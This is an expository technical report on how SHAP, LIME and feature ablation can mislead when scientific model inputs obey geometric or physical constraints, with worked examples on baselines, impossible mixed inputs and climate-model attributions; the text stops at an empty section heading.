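# How SHAP, LIME and feature ablation can mislead when inputs obey geometric or physical constraints

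## What the methods compute and what it means for inputs to be constrained

SHAP, LIME and feature ablation are feature attribution methods. Each scores how much every input, or feature, contributed to one of a trained model's predictions. All three change the inputs, run the model again and compare the new output with the old one. They use only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or any other function that turns numbers into a number.

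The inputs to scientific models often depend on one another. The squares of the sine and cosine of an angle add up to one, the mineral fractions of a rock also add up to one, and the velocities in a moving fluid obey the conservation of mass. A method that changes one input and keeps the rest fixed can break these constraints, and the model then returns a prediction for a case that cannot occur. Researchers disagree about how much this harms the explanation.

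### Change, run again, compare

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and feature ablation, work by removing features from a model and recording the effect. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which behaviour of the model they record, and how they summarize the results as scores. Most models need a number for every input, so a method usually "removes" a feature by replacing its value. The replacement, called the baseline, is often zero or the feature's average, and the scores depend on this choice.

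Feature ablation is the simplest of the three. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, a paper on a widely used software library, write it as

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by its baseline } b_i).$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ the input and $\phi_i$ the score of feature $i$. The method needs one extra run of the model per feature. An early version slid a grey patch across a photograph and recorded how the probability of the correct label fell. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used a version that sets one feature at a time to zero. They also found that patch size strongly influences the result. In their example image, only larger patches picked out the main subject.

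In this report, "ablation" always means replacing a feature's values in a trained model without retraining it. Covert and colleagues use "feature ablation" for training a new model without the feature, and so does *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes* (2026), an atmospheric study that contrasts it with SHAP. Retraining measures how much information a feature adds to the learning problem, and it never gives the model a made-up input, because the new model doesn't take that feature as an input.

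LIME changes many features at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The method first represents the input as a string of ones, one for each part of the input. It then makes perturbed copies by switching random selections of ones to zeros, turns each string $z'$ back into a full input $z$, and runs the model on it. Finally it looks for the simple model $g$, usually linear, that minimises

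$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr).$$

The weight $\pi_x$ is larger for copies closer to the original; $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps $g$ short enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores. In an image, a zero turns a patch grey. In a table of numbers, Covert and colleagues report that LIME draws a replacement for each removed feature independently of the others. The weighting does not detect broken constraints, since a copy can be very close to the original and still describe something that cannot exist.

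### Shapley values and SHAP

The third method borrows from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. In the version for models, the features are the players. A coalition $S$ is the set of features kept at their true values, and a value function $v(S)$ gives each coalition a number, usually the model's output once the absent features are filled in. The Shapley value of feature $i$ among $d$ features is

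$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is the change in value when $i$ joins the coalition $S$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when all features arrive in random order. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of arrival.

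Take a model with two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, the input (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0). There are four coalitions:

| Features kept | Input given to the model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $x_1$ | (1, 0) | 4 |
| $x_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 |
| both | (1, 1) | 6 |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 4, and $x_2$ then adds 2. If $x_2$ comes first, it adds nothing, and $x_1$ then adds 6. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a score of (4 + 6)/2 = 5 and $x_2$ a score of (2 + 0)/2 = 1. The scores sum to 6, the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.

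Ablation on the same model gives 6 and 2, which sum to 8 because each feature gets full credit for the term they share. A LIME fit to the same four rows, with equal weights and no penalty, has coefficients of 5 and 1 and an intercept of −0.5, so it predicts 5.5 where the model outputs 6. Whichever scoring rule is used, only the last row of the table is a real case, and the other three are constructed by the method.

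SHAP is the family of methods that compute or approximate these values for a model's predictions. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it with a particular value function and two successive shortcuts:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \;\approx\; f\bigl(x_S, \mathbb{E}[X_{\bar S}]\bigr).$$

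The first expression is the average prediction over all cases that share the kept values $x_S$. Computing it is hard because it requires knowing how the absent features $X_{\bar S}$ behave given the kept ones. The second expression draws the absent features from the data without regard to the kept ones, which gives the same answer if the features are independent. The third plugs in the averages of the absent features, which gives the same answer if the model is also linear. The first two are called the conditional and the marginal value function, and much of the dispute over SHAP concerns the choice between them. For constrained inputs, the independence assumption is known from the start to be false, because two features are not independent if one limits the values the other can take.

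Exact computation needs $2^d$ coalitions, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, samples coalitions and fits a linear model to them much as LIME does. It replaces LIME's distance weighting with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With ten features, a coalition of one has a weight of 0.1 and a coalition of five about 0.0014. A coalition of nine also has a weight of 0.1, so an input with one true value and nine filled-in values influences the fit as much as an input with nine true values and one filled-in value.

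### Kinds of constraint

An input is admissible if it satisfies every constraint of its domain, and inadmissible otherwise. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021), a study of network intrusion and phishing data, describes these constraints as relationships between features that encode the rules or structures of the underlying phenomena. Changes that ignore the constraints easily break them. A standard technique that makes small changes to inputs until a classifier errs violated constraints in up to 82% of the inputs it altered.

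Geometric identities are the easiest constraints to check. Many models take the time of day as a sine and a cosine, because a plain number from 0 to 24 puts 23:00 and midnight far apart. In *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* (2026), 14:30 becomes roughly (−0.61, −0.79), a point on a circle of radius one. The pair (−0.61, 0.20) lies inside the circle, so it doesn't correspond to any time of day. *Outperforming Self-Attention Mechanisms in Solar Irradiance Forecasting via Physics-Guided Neural Networks* (2026) encodes both the hour and the day of the year this way, so each of the two pairs has to lie on its own circle.

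Shares of a whole must sum to one, and the set of inputs that satisfy this is called the simplex. Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, give rocks in geology and species in ecology as examples. Setting the first share of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to zero leaves a sum of 0.5, which is outside the simplex. Describing a valid change to one share therefore means specifying what happens to all the others. *Supervised Learning and Model Analysis with Compositional Data* (2022) notes that common measures of feature influence evaluate the model outside the simplex. Each share is also one minus the sum of the others, so it adds no information to them. Bhaduri, Ma and Janson (2025), in *Compositional Covariate Importance Testing via Partial Conjunction of Bivariate Hypotheses*, point out that standard tests of whether a feature matters given the others therefore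 have no power, and that even the idea of a relevant feature becomes ambiguous.

Some features are computed from others. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) uses a table of loan applicants in which age determines life stage. When Kernel SHAP keeps an applicant's age of 35 and takes the other values from a 63-year-old, it runs the model on a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". The dependence runs only one way, because many ages share the life stage "middle". Scientific data sets contain many such columns, for instance a wind speed stored beside the two wind components it is computed from.

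A conservation law links values at many places. In a fluid of constant density, as much must flow into any region as flows out. If a method sets the velocities in one patch to zero and leaves the surroundings unchanged, fluid flows into the edge of the patch without a matching outflow. *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?* (2026), which masks parts of measured flows to test forecasting networks, states that the masked flows are diagnostic inputs and do not solve the governing equations.

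Boundary conditions constrain a function at the edges of its domain. If both ends of a metal rod sit in ice water, a temperature profile with 7 °C at one end violates the boundary conditions, however smooth it is. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) computes Shapley values for neural operators, which are networks that take a whole function, such as an initial temperature profile, and return another. The paper states that its masked inputs need not satisfy boundary conditions, because the method explains the network and not the equation behind it.

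The states that a dynamical system visits form a looser constraint. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the Lorenz-63 system, three equations long used as a small model of chaotic weather. Its trajectories converge on a butterfly-shaped set of states, the attractor. The all-zero state lies off the attractor, and the system never visits it once settled. The average of the visited states may lie off the attractor too. But the all-zero state is an unstable resting point of the equations, and the system can be started there. It is inadmissible only for a model meant to describe the system after it has settled.

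### Unlike the data, or impossible

Real data usually fill only a thin, curved part of the space of possible inputs. This part is called the data manifold, and inputs outside it are off-manifold. Some inputs are further off-manifold than others. If a weather station's record high is 39 °C, a reading of 40 °C is slightly outside the data and 55 °C is far outside. Miglani and colleagues warn that a model's outputs may be inaccurate for off-manifold inputs, and the inaccuracy probably grows with distance from the manifold.

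Impossibility does not come in degrees. Shares that sum to 1.03 fail to form a composition just as shares that sum to 1.3 do, even if the model gives a sensible answer for them. In practice, rounding and measurement error can make valid inputs miss the constraint slightly. For example, the squares of −0.61 and −0.79 add up to 0.996 instead of 1. A sensible check therefore allows a small tolerance based on the precision of the numbers, though the constraint itself remains exact.

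An input can be possible even if nothing like it appears in the data. A solar data set recorded from March to October has no January rows, but January is still a point on the circle. An input can also resemble the data and be impossible. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024) checked the output of generative models trained to imitate real tables against known constraints. In more than half of the experiments, over 50% of the generated rows broke at least one constraint, and in one case all of them did. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) also found that unconstrained generators placed rows in forbidden regions. These studies concern generators rather than explanations, but they are directly relevant to any method that fills in absent features with a model trained to imitate the data.

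Data alone often cannot show whether an absent input is impossible or merely unobserved, so calling an input inadmissible requires knowing where the numbers come from. Sarpong and Commey discuss a two-feature model at the input (1, 1) where the data always have $x_1 = x_2$, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) fall off the manifold. The features could still differ in future data if they are readings from two thermometers in one room, but not if one is a copy of the other. Similarly, the only 35-year-old in the excerpt of Lee and colleagues' loan table is self-employed, but a salaried applicant of that age is possible.

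### The quarter circle

Later examples use one small constraint, the quarter circle: two features $x$ and $y$, neither of them negative, with

$$x^2 + y^2 = 1.$$

Two features $x$ and $y$ can stand for the cosine and sine of an angle between 0 and 90 degrees, so neither is negative and $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. The point (0.6, 0.8) satisfies this constraint, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (0.6, 0.6) does not, although 0.6 is an ordinary value for either feature alone. Knowing $x$ determines $y = \sqrt{1 - x^2}$, whereas on a full circle it would usually leave two possible values, one positive and one negative. Neither feature can therefore change unless the other does. Zero is also an allowed value, but $x = 0$ occurs only with $y = 1$, at an angle of 90 degrees.

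## Why setting an input to zero does not remove its effect

Methods that leave out a feature usually replace its value with zero. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) describes a vector of zeros as standard practice. Zero affects the model's output just as any other value of the feature does, although it looks neutral because it often means that nothing is there.

### The baseline in the arithmetic

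A linear model shows this most plainly. Let

$$f(x) = c + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

Under ablation with a baseline $b_i$, all the other terms cancel, which leaves

$$\phi_i = w_ix_i - w_ib_i = w_i(x_i - b_i).$$

In a linear model, feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ only if its baseline $b_i$ is 0, though people often assume it always does. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) start from this example in *Carefully choose the baseline*, a paper for climate and weather researchers. They point out that even the simplest model has no single right attribution until someone chooses a baseline.

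Switching to another method doesn't help. In a linear model, changing feature $i$ from its baseline $b_i$ to its actual value $x_i$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - b_i)$, whatever the other features are set to, so its Shapley value is the same number. LIME also gives this number if it fills each switched-off feature with $b_i$ and fits without a penalty, because the output is then exactly linear in the ones and zeros. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) proved that, with a zero baseline, ablation and three methods based on gradients or on differences from a reference all give exact Shapley values on linear models. They also remark that replacing features with zero implicitly defines a baseline, even if the user never chose one.

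A feature that already equals its baseline scores zero under ablation, and under Shapley values with a single baseline, because replacing it changes nothing. This is true even for non-linear models. For example, a model may predict a poor harvest entirely because no rain fell, but with a baseline of zero, rainfall scores zero. Mamalakis and colleagues named this problem "ignorant to zero input".

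The score also depends on where the measurement scale starts. Suppose a model contains the term $wT$, with the temperature $T$ in degrees Celsius. For kelvin, the term becomes $w(T_K - 273.15)$, and the constant can absorb the shift. The two versions make the same prediction for every temperature. At 20 °C, which is 293.15 K, setting the temperature input to zero gives

$$w(20 - 0) = 20w \qquad\text{or}\qquad w(293.15 - 0) = 293.15w.$$

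Suppose a linear model's output rises by $w$ for each degree Celsius, and the day is 20 °C. Setting the temperature input to zero compares the day with the freezing point of water if the input is in Celsius, which gives a score of $20w$, and with absolute zero if it is in kelvin, which gives about $293w$. In Fahrenheit the score would be about $37.8w$. The choice of unit can therefore change which feature looks most important. With $w = 0.1$ and another feature that scores 3, temperature ranks second in Celsius, with a score of 2, and first in kelvin, with 29.3.

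The difference disappears if the baseline is a physical state instead of a number. Baselines of 15 °C and 288.15 K are the same state, and both give $5w$. Switching to a unit with the same zero point doesn't change the result either. Converting from metres to kilometres divides the input by 1,000 and multiplies its weight by 1,000, so their product stays the same.

Categories have the same problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares two versions of one linear model, one coding male as 0 and the other as 1. With an all-zero baseline, the same man's gender gets an attribution of 0 in the first version and −10 in the second. The paper concludes that "the meaning of zero can be arbitrary". Zero means male in the first version, so only the second score compares male with female.

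### What zero stands for

For many scientific inputs, zero describes a definite and sometimes drastic condition rather than an absence. It does mean absence for some features, such as rainfall, and Stiller and colleagues note that zero in the heat equation just represents a state of no heat.

An angle of zero is still a direction. For wind, 0° means from the north, so setting the angle to zero changes a southerly wind to a northerly one. If the model takes the cosine and sine of the angle instead, a cosine of zero means wind from due east or due west. Setting both to zero gives the centre of the unit circle, which doesn't correspond to any direction.

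Modellers often take logarithms of inputs that span many orders of magnitude, such as chemical concentrations or the energies of particles in a collider. Setting the logarithm to zero sets the underlying quantity to one, since log 1 = 0. A quantity of zero would require a logarithm of minus infinity. The baseline therefore depends on the unit. A concentration of 5 milligrams per litre has a base-10 logarithm of 0.70, but if it is expressed in micrograms per litre, the logarithm is 3.70. Zeroing the input compares the sample with one milligram per litre in the first case and with one microgram per litre in the second.

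Setting a coefficient in an equation to zero can have a more drastic effect. Permeability measures how easily a fluid passes through rock or soil. Flow is proportional to permeability times the pressure gradient, so no pressure difference can push fluid through a region with zero permeability. Stiller and colleagues point out that zeroing one cell of a permeability map therefore makes that cell impermeable. The change in the model's output then reflects the fluid's detour around the cell. In their tests, the attribution maps for a zero baseline and a mean baseline were uncorrelated.

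Setting a point's coordinates to zero keeps the point in the input but moves it to the origin, a location that somebody chose. *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data* (2021) explains a network that receives the shape of a patient's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, as a cloud of points. Moving one of these points to the origin, which has no anatomical meaning, distorts the surface. The paper instead moves each point to a matching point on a hull that encloses all patients' clouds, so every patient has the same reference.

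The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are scaled before they reach the model. Modellers often standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes zero stand for the mean. If a station's temperatures average 12 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C, a 20 °C day enters the model as 1, and setting that input to zero compares it with a 12 °C day. If the modeller instead rescales the data to run from 0 to 1, zero stands for the coldest day in the training set. Higgs and colleagues note that standardising data from the Lorenz system turns the all-zero input from a state off the attractor into the mean state. The same explanation code can therefore make different comparisons, depending on a processing step that readers of the scores may never see.

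### The average can be impossible too

Using the mean as the baseline instead of zero removes the dependence on units and coding. In the example of the man's gender, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* finds the same attribution under both codings when the baseline is the mean. But that mean is half male and half female, a value that never occurs in the data.

Continuous features can have the same problem. On the quarter circle, let the angle $\theta$ be spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. The mean of $x = \cos\theta$ is

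$$\frac{2}{\pi}\int_0^{\pi/2}\cos\theta\,d\theta = \frac{2}{\pi} \approx 0.64,$$

and the mean of $y = \sin\theta$ is the same. The mean input is therefore (0.64, 0.64). Its distance from the centre is $\sqrt{2}\times 2/\pi \approx 0.90$, not 1, so no angle has these coordinates. If the angles go all the way round, as the hours of a day do, the mean is (0, 0). The zero baseline and the mean baseline are then the same impossible time of day.

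Averaging preserves linear constraints but generally breaks curved ones. The average of many rock compositions still sums to one, the average of many constant-density flows still conserves mass, and the average of many temperature profiles with both ends at 0 °C also has both ends at 0 °C. Stiller and colleagues use training-set averages as the baseline for some of their flow data because such a field satisfies the boundary conditions and the geometry. The relation between wind velocity and speed is a curved constraint. If the wind blows at 5 metres per second from the east half the time and from the west the other half, its average velocity is zero but its average speed is 5 metres per second. A baseline built from these averages is physically impossible, because air with zero velocity must also have zero speed.

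Medians happen to work on the quarter circle. The median of each coordinate is 0.71, which corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, because the cosine only falls and the sine only rises as the angle grows. On the full circle, both medians are zero again. It is safer to choose the baseline before the encoding, by picking an actual angle, hour or wind and computing every input that depends on it.

### Four baselines for one climate network

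Mamalakis and colleagues drew geoscientists' attention to the issue with an experiment on simulated climate. They used 80 runs of one climate model, which covered the years 1850 to 2100 and differed only in their natural variability. A small neural network received a map of one run's yearly mean temperatures at 10,512 grid points and had to predict the global mean temperature averaged over all 80 runs. This required separating the warming shared by all the runs from fluctuations such as El Niño. The network was trained on 70 runs and had an average error of about 0.07 °C on the other ten.

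They then used Deep SHAP and Integrated Gradients to explain a single prediction, 15.4 °C for the year 2022 in one run. Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values by passing them back through the network layer by layer. Integrated Gradients multiplies each input's difference from the baseline by the average slope of the output with respect to that input, taken along the straight line from the baseline to the actual inputs. The scores from either method add up to the prediction minus the network's output for the baseline.

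| Baseline map | Network output for the baseline | Sum of the scores | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

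The maps differed in pattern as well as in magnitude. The Himalayas were among the most important regions when the baseline was the nineteenth century, but not when it was zero. Many parts of the deep tropics stood out only with the zero baseline. With the same baseline, the two methods gave almost identical maps, so in this experiment the baseline mattered far more than the method.

Some of the maps seem to show what the network had learned. The Arctic and Antarctic received little credit for the warming since the nineteenth century, although they had warmed strongly. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be reliable signs of global warming. The 2025 map contained a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, but the scores did not highlight it, which suggests that the network had learned to ignore it.

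Their interpretation of the zero-baseline scores is less convincing, because much of the pattern probably has a simpler explanation, the Celsius scale. They take the large scores between 55°S and 55°N as evidence that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet well above 0 °C. But they also describe the task as semi-linear, and in a nearly linear network the score of each grid point is roughly its weight times its distance from the baseline. A tropical point at 27 °C has its weight multiplied by 27, and a point at 2 °C by only 2. With temperatures in kelvin and a baseline of 0 K, the multipliers would be about 300 and 275, and the tropics would lose most of their lead.

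The experiment covers one prediction by one small network, and there is no known correct map to compare the results with, so it shows that the baseline changes the answer but not which baseline is best. Mamalakis and colleagues reported that geoscientists using attribution methods typically did not discuss the baseline. Some methods fix it at zero unless the user modifies the method, and Higgs and colleagues were still warning in 2026 that users easily overlook this choice.

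### Different baselines, different questions

Mamalakis and colleagues regard this dependence on the baseline as useful. With the nineteenth-century baseline, the scores indicate which regions made 2022 warmer than 1850–1880, and with the 2025 baseline, which regions made it cooler than 2025. Both sets of scores can be correct, just as a mountain can be 3,000 metres above sea level and 1,200 metres above the valley floor.

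Sarpong and Commey defend the same view with the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and each feature gets a Shapley value of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), only the second feature differs from the input, so it gets all the credit. They conclude that baseline dependence is a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the resulting scores as canonical. A reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell what comparison the scores describe, and may mistake a difference between baselines for a disagreement between methods.

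With constrained inputs, a stated baseline can still fail if it describes a state that cannot occur. Compare two models on the quarter circle:

$$f = x + y, \qquad g = x + y + 10\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1).$$

The bracket is zero at every admissible point, so $f$ and $g$ give the same output for every angle, and measurements of real angles cannot distinguish them. At (0.6, 0.8) both output 1.4. The baseline (0, 0) does not correspond to any angle, and there $f$ outputs 0 and $g$ outputs −10, so the Shapley values sum to 1.4 for $f$ and 11.4 for $g$. The mean baseline does not correspond to an angle either, and it gives sums of about 0.13 and 2.02. If the baseline is the point (1, 0), which is the angle 0°, both sums are 0.4.

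The scores for an impossible baseline still correctly describe the function $f$ or $g$. But they no longer explain why one state occurred rather than another, because the second state doesn't exist. Higgs and colleagues call the climate baselines they discuss, including the zero map, physically defensible. That is hard to accept for the zero map, which represents a planet with a yearly mean of 0 °C everywhere, since sunlight heats the tropics more than the poles. The historical baseline is much easier to defend.

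### Choosing a baseline

Sarpong and Commey include the baseline in their reporting checklist. Researchers who average over many baselines should also state where these came from and how many they used. Stiller and colleagues likewise advise reporting the baseline with the scores.

Sources agree less on which baseline to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that the choice between zero, mean and median can fundamentally change the attribution. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites Google guidance that recommends a single baseline only where an "informative reference" value exists. Scientific problems often have one. Higgs and colleagues suggest that weather and other dynamical systems use the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast, or another member of an ensemble of forecasts. A forecast from a physical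 model has an advantage over an average when the constraints are curved, because the forecast is itself a simulated state. Stiller and colleagues recommend a mean baseline for quantities such as permeability and density, which cannot be zero, and near boundaries where zero would violate the boundary condition.

Averaging over many baselines avoids having to pick one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that Shapley values with the marginal value function are the average of the single-baseline values over all the cases in a reference set. Every baseline is then a real case, whereas a mean baseline can contain impossible values, such as a sex halfway between male and female. For a linear model, both methods give the same result, since the average of $w(x - b)$ over the data is $w(x - \bar b)$, but for other models the results can differ. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work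 in particle physics in which averaging over background events, the collisions without the signal of interest, gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. The attributions still depend on the choice of reference set, since a summer day is warm compared with the whole year but ordinary compared with other summer days.

Other proposals define a neutral baseline by the model's output. In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) recommend that users of classifiers choose a suitable baseline for each input from the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. They tested the idea on synthetic data. *FRInGe* sets the reference among the model's possible predictions, so users need not pick a reference input by hand. However, an input that gives a neutral output can still be impossible. For example, a point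 on the decision boundary may violate a conservation law. A model that predicts a temperature or a flow rate also has no decision boundary from which to take a baseline.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) defines an ideal baseline for medical data as one that has a neutral prediction and differs from the patient only in a minimal set of causal features. It proves that Integrated Gradients then assigns all attribution to those features. The proof is sound but establishes little, because the method always gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value. The hard part is finding the causal features, which must be done before the method runs.

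For constrained inputs, the best baseline is usually a recorded or simulated state that fits the scientific question, with every dependent input computed from it. Ablation, LIME and SHAP can still create inputs that violate the constraints, because they mix baseline values with values from the input being explained. For example, the input (0.6, 0.8) and the baseline (1, 0) both lie on the quarter circle, but combining the input's first value with the baseline's second gives (0.6, 0), which does not.

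## How changing features separately produces impossible inputs

Mixing (0.6, 0.8) with (1, 0) gave an impossible input, and so does mixing any other two angles. Take two points on the quarter circle, $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, and combine the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other. Since $y_2^2 = 1 - x_2^2$,

$$x_1^2 + y_2^2 = 1 + (x_1^2 - x_2^2).$$

The right-hand side equals one only if $x_1 = x_2$, which makes the two points identical. The sum for the opposite mixture differs from one by the same amount in the other direction. For (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the squares add up to 0.36 in the mixture (0.6, 0) and to 1.64 in the mixture (1, 0.8). The model still returns a number for each mixture, and both numbers are used to compute the scores.

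### When mixing breaks a constraint

Shares of a whole have a fixed sum, like the squared coordinates of a point on the circle. Suppose one rock has mineral shares of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and another has (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Combining the first share of the first rock with the other two shares of the second gives a total of 1.3 instead of 1, and the opposite mixture gives 0.7. Only the middle share can be swapped on its own without changing the total, because it is the same in both rocks.

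Mixing feature values from different admissible inputs always produces another admissible input only if the admissible set is shaped like a box, meaning that every combination of allowed feature values is admissible. If all mixtures were admissible, one could swap in any allowed value for each feature, one at a time, and always end at an admissible input. A constraint that ties features together rules out some of these combinations, so some mixtures must violate it.

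How many mixed inputs break a constraint depends on the constraint. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) note that if $d$ underlying quantities determine $n$ features, the data satisfy $n - d$ equations, which mixed inputs generally break. For example, a table might describe the wind by its two velocity components, its speed, and the sine and cosine of its direction. The two velocity components determine the other three features, so three equations link the five features, and changing any one feature alone almost always breaks at least one equation.

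Looser constraints forbid only some combinations. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) gives the example of a model that takes both gender and pregnancy status, where shuffling either column produces pregnant men. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeats other examples from the literature, such as retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Some shuffled rows will still describe ordinary people, so here the share of impossible inputs depends on the data.

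With ten features and one baseline, Shapley values use 1,024 coalitions, and all but two can mix values from the original input with values from the baseline. The exceptions keep either every original value or none. Ablation uses fewer inputs, but each altered input is also a mixture. Features outside the constraint can change freely. For example, humidity can vary independently of the sine and cosine of the hour, as long as no other law links it to them.

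### Why training leaves the output undetermined

The two models compared earlier on the quarter circle differed only by a multiple of $x^2 + y^2 - 1$, which is zero at every real angle. To see how much freedom this leaves, let

$$f(x, y) = x + c\,(x^2 + y^2 - 1),$$

where $c$ can be any number. On the quarter circle $f$ equals $x$ whatever $c$ is, so a version with $c = 0$ and a version with $c = 100$ have the same training error and the same test error. No admissible data can reveal $c$, no matter how much of it there is.

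Rounding barely changes this. For the rounded time of day (−0.61, −0.79), a $c$ of 1 shifts the prediction by 0.004, usually much less than the model's ordinary error.

Frye and colleagues show that any model can be rewritten in this way, using whatever constraints its data satisfy. Rewriting can even remove a feature. On the quarter circle, $x = \sqrt{1 - y^2}$, so the model $h = \sqrt{1 - y^2}$ agrees with $f$ at every angle without using $x$. They tried something similar on census data, with a network that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. After further training that penalised dependence on sex, the network still made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, but the average Shapley value of sex over the data, computed with the marginal value function, fell to zero.

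The researchers in that experiment changed the model on purpose, but the gap also exists without any such intent. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) points out that a model can match the true function wherever there are data, and so have zero error, yet have very different Shapley values from the true function. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an image example. If a classifier happens to label pictures with many random black pixels as "dog", this can strongly affect the explanation of a real dog photograph, because the method removes pixels by turning them black.

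If the data do not determine $c$, something else in the training does, often partly the random weights the model starts with. Take a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and data in which the two inputs are always equal and the target is their common value. Any two weights that add up to one fit perfectly. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Because the inputs are equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays fixed. If the model starts at (0.3, −0.1) it ends at (0.7, 0.3), and if it starts at (−0.2, 0.4) it ends at (0.2, 0.8). At the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the weights are also the scores, so the two models rank the features in opposite orders while making identical predictions on the data.

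Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the same thing happens in a simple neural network. They assume that the training data lie in a flat subspace through the origin, such as a plane in three-dimensional space. Training then changes only the part of each neuron's weights that lies along the subspace, and the part at right angles to it keeps its random starting value. As a result, the output has a slope pointing away from the data. With high probability the size of this slope is at least

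$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}},$$

where $k$ of the $m$ neurons are active at the input, and $\ell$ of the $d$ dimensions lie off the subspace. If half the neurons are active and half the dimensions are off the subspace, the bound is about 0.35.

Smaller starting weights or a training penalty on large weights make the slope smaller. In the two-input example, both measures bring the result close to (0.5, 0.5). That result comes from the training method, since the data fit (0.7, 0.3) just as well.

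The proof covers two-layer networks in which only the first layer is trained. It assumes that the data lie in a flat subspace, as velocity fields do when they conserve mass in a fluid of constant density. The quarter circle doesn't meet this assumption because points at different angles span the whole plane. No part of the weights stays frozen, so training on the circle influences the output at nearby points off the circle, but it doesn't determine that output, as the free choice of $c$ shows.

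*Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) looked for the effect in networks that predict how DNA sequences regulate genes. The input has four numbers for each position, one for each possible letter. The number for the actual letter is 1 and the other three are 0, so they always add up to one. The researchers measured the angle between the slope of the output and the surface where the four numbers add up to one. In networks trained on synthetic sequences, about 20–40% of positions had an angle above 30°, and about 5–15% above 60°. Networks trained on laboratory data gave similar results. Larger random starting weights made the effect stronger, which fits the explanation that training leaves those weights partly unchanged.

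However, most of the angles were small, and the networks' behaviour largely followed the constraint surface even though nothing in the data required it. The problem also did not affect explanations that replace one DNA letter with another, because each replacement changes two of the four numbers together, so the altered input is still a valid sequence.

### One prediction, many explanations

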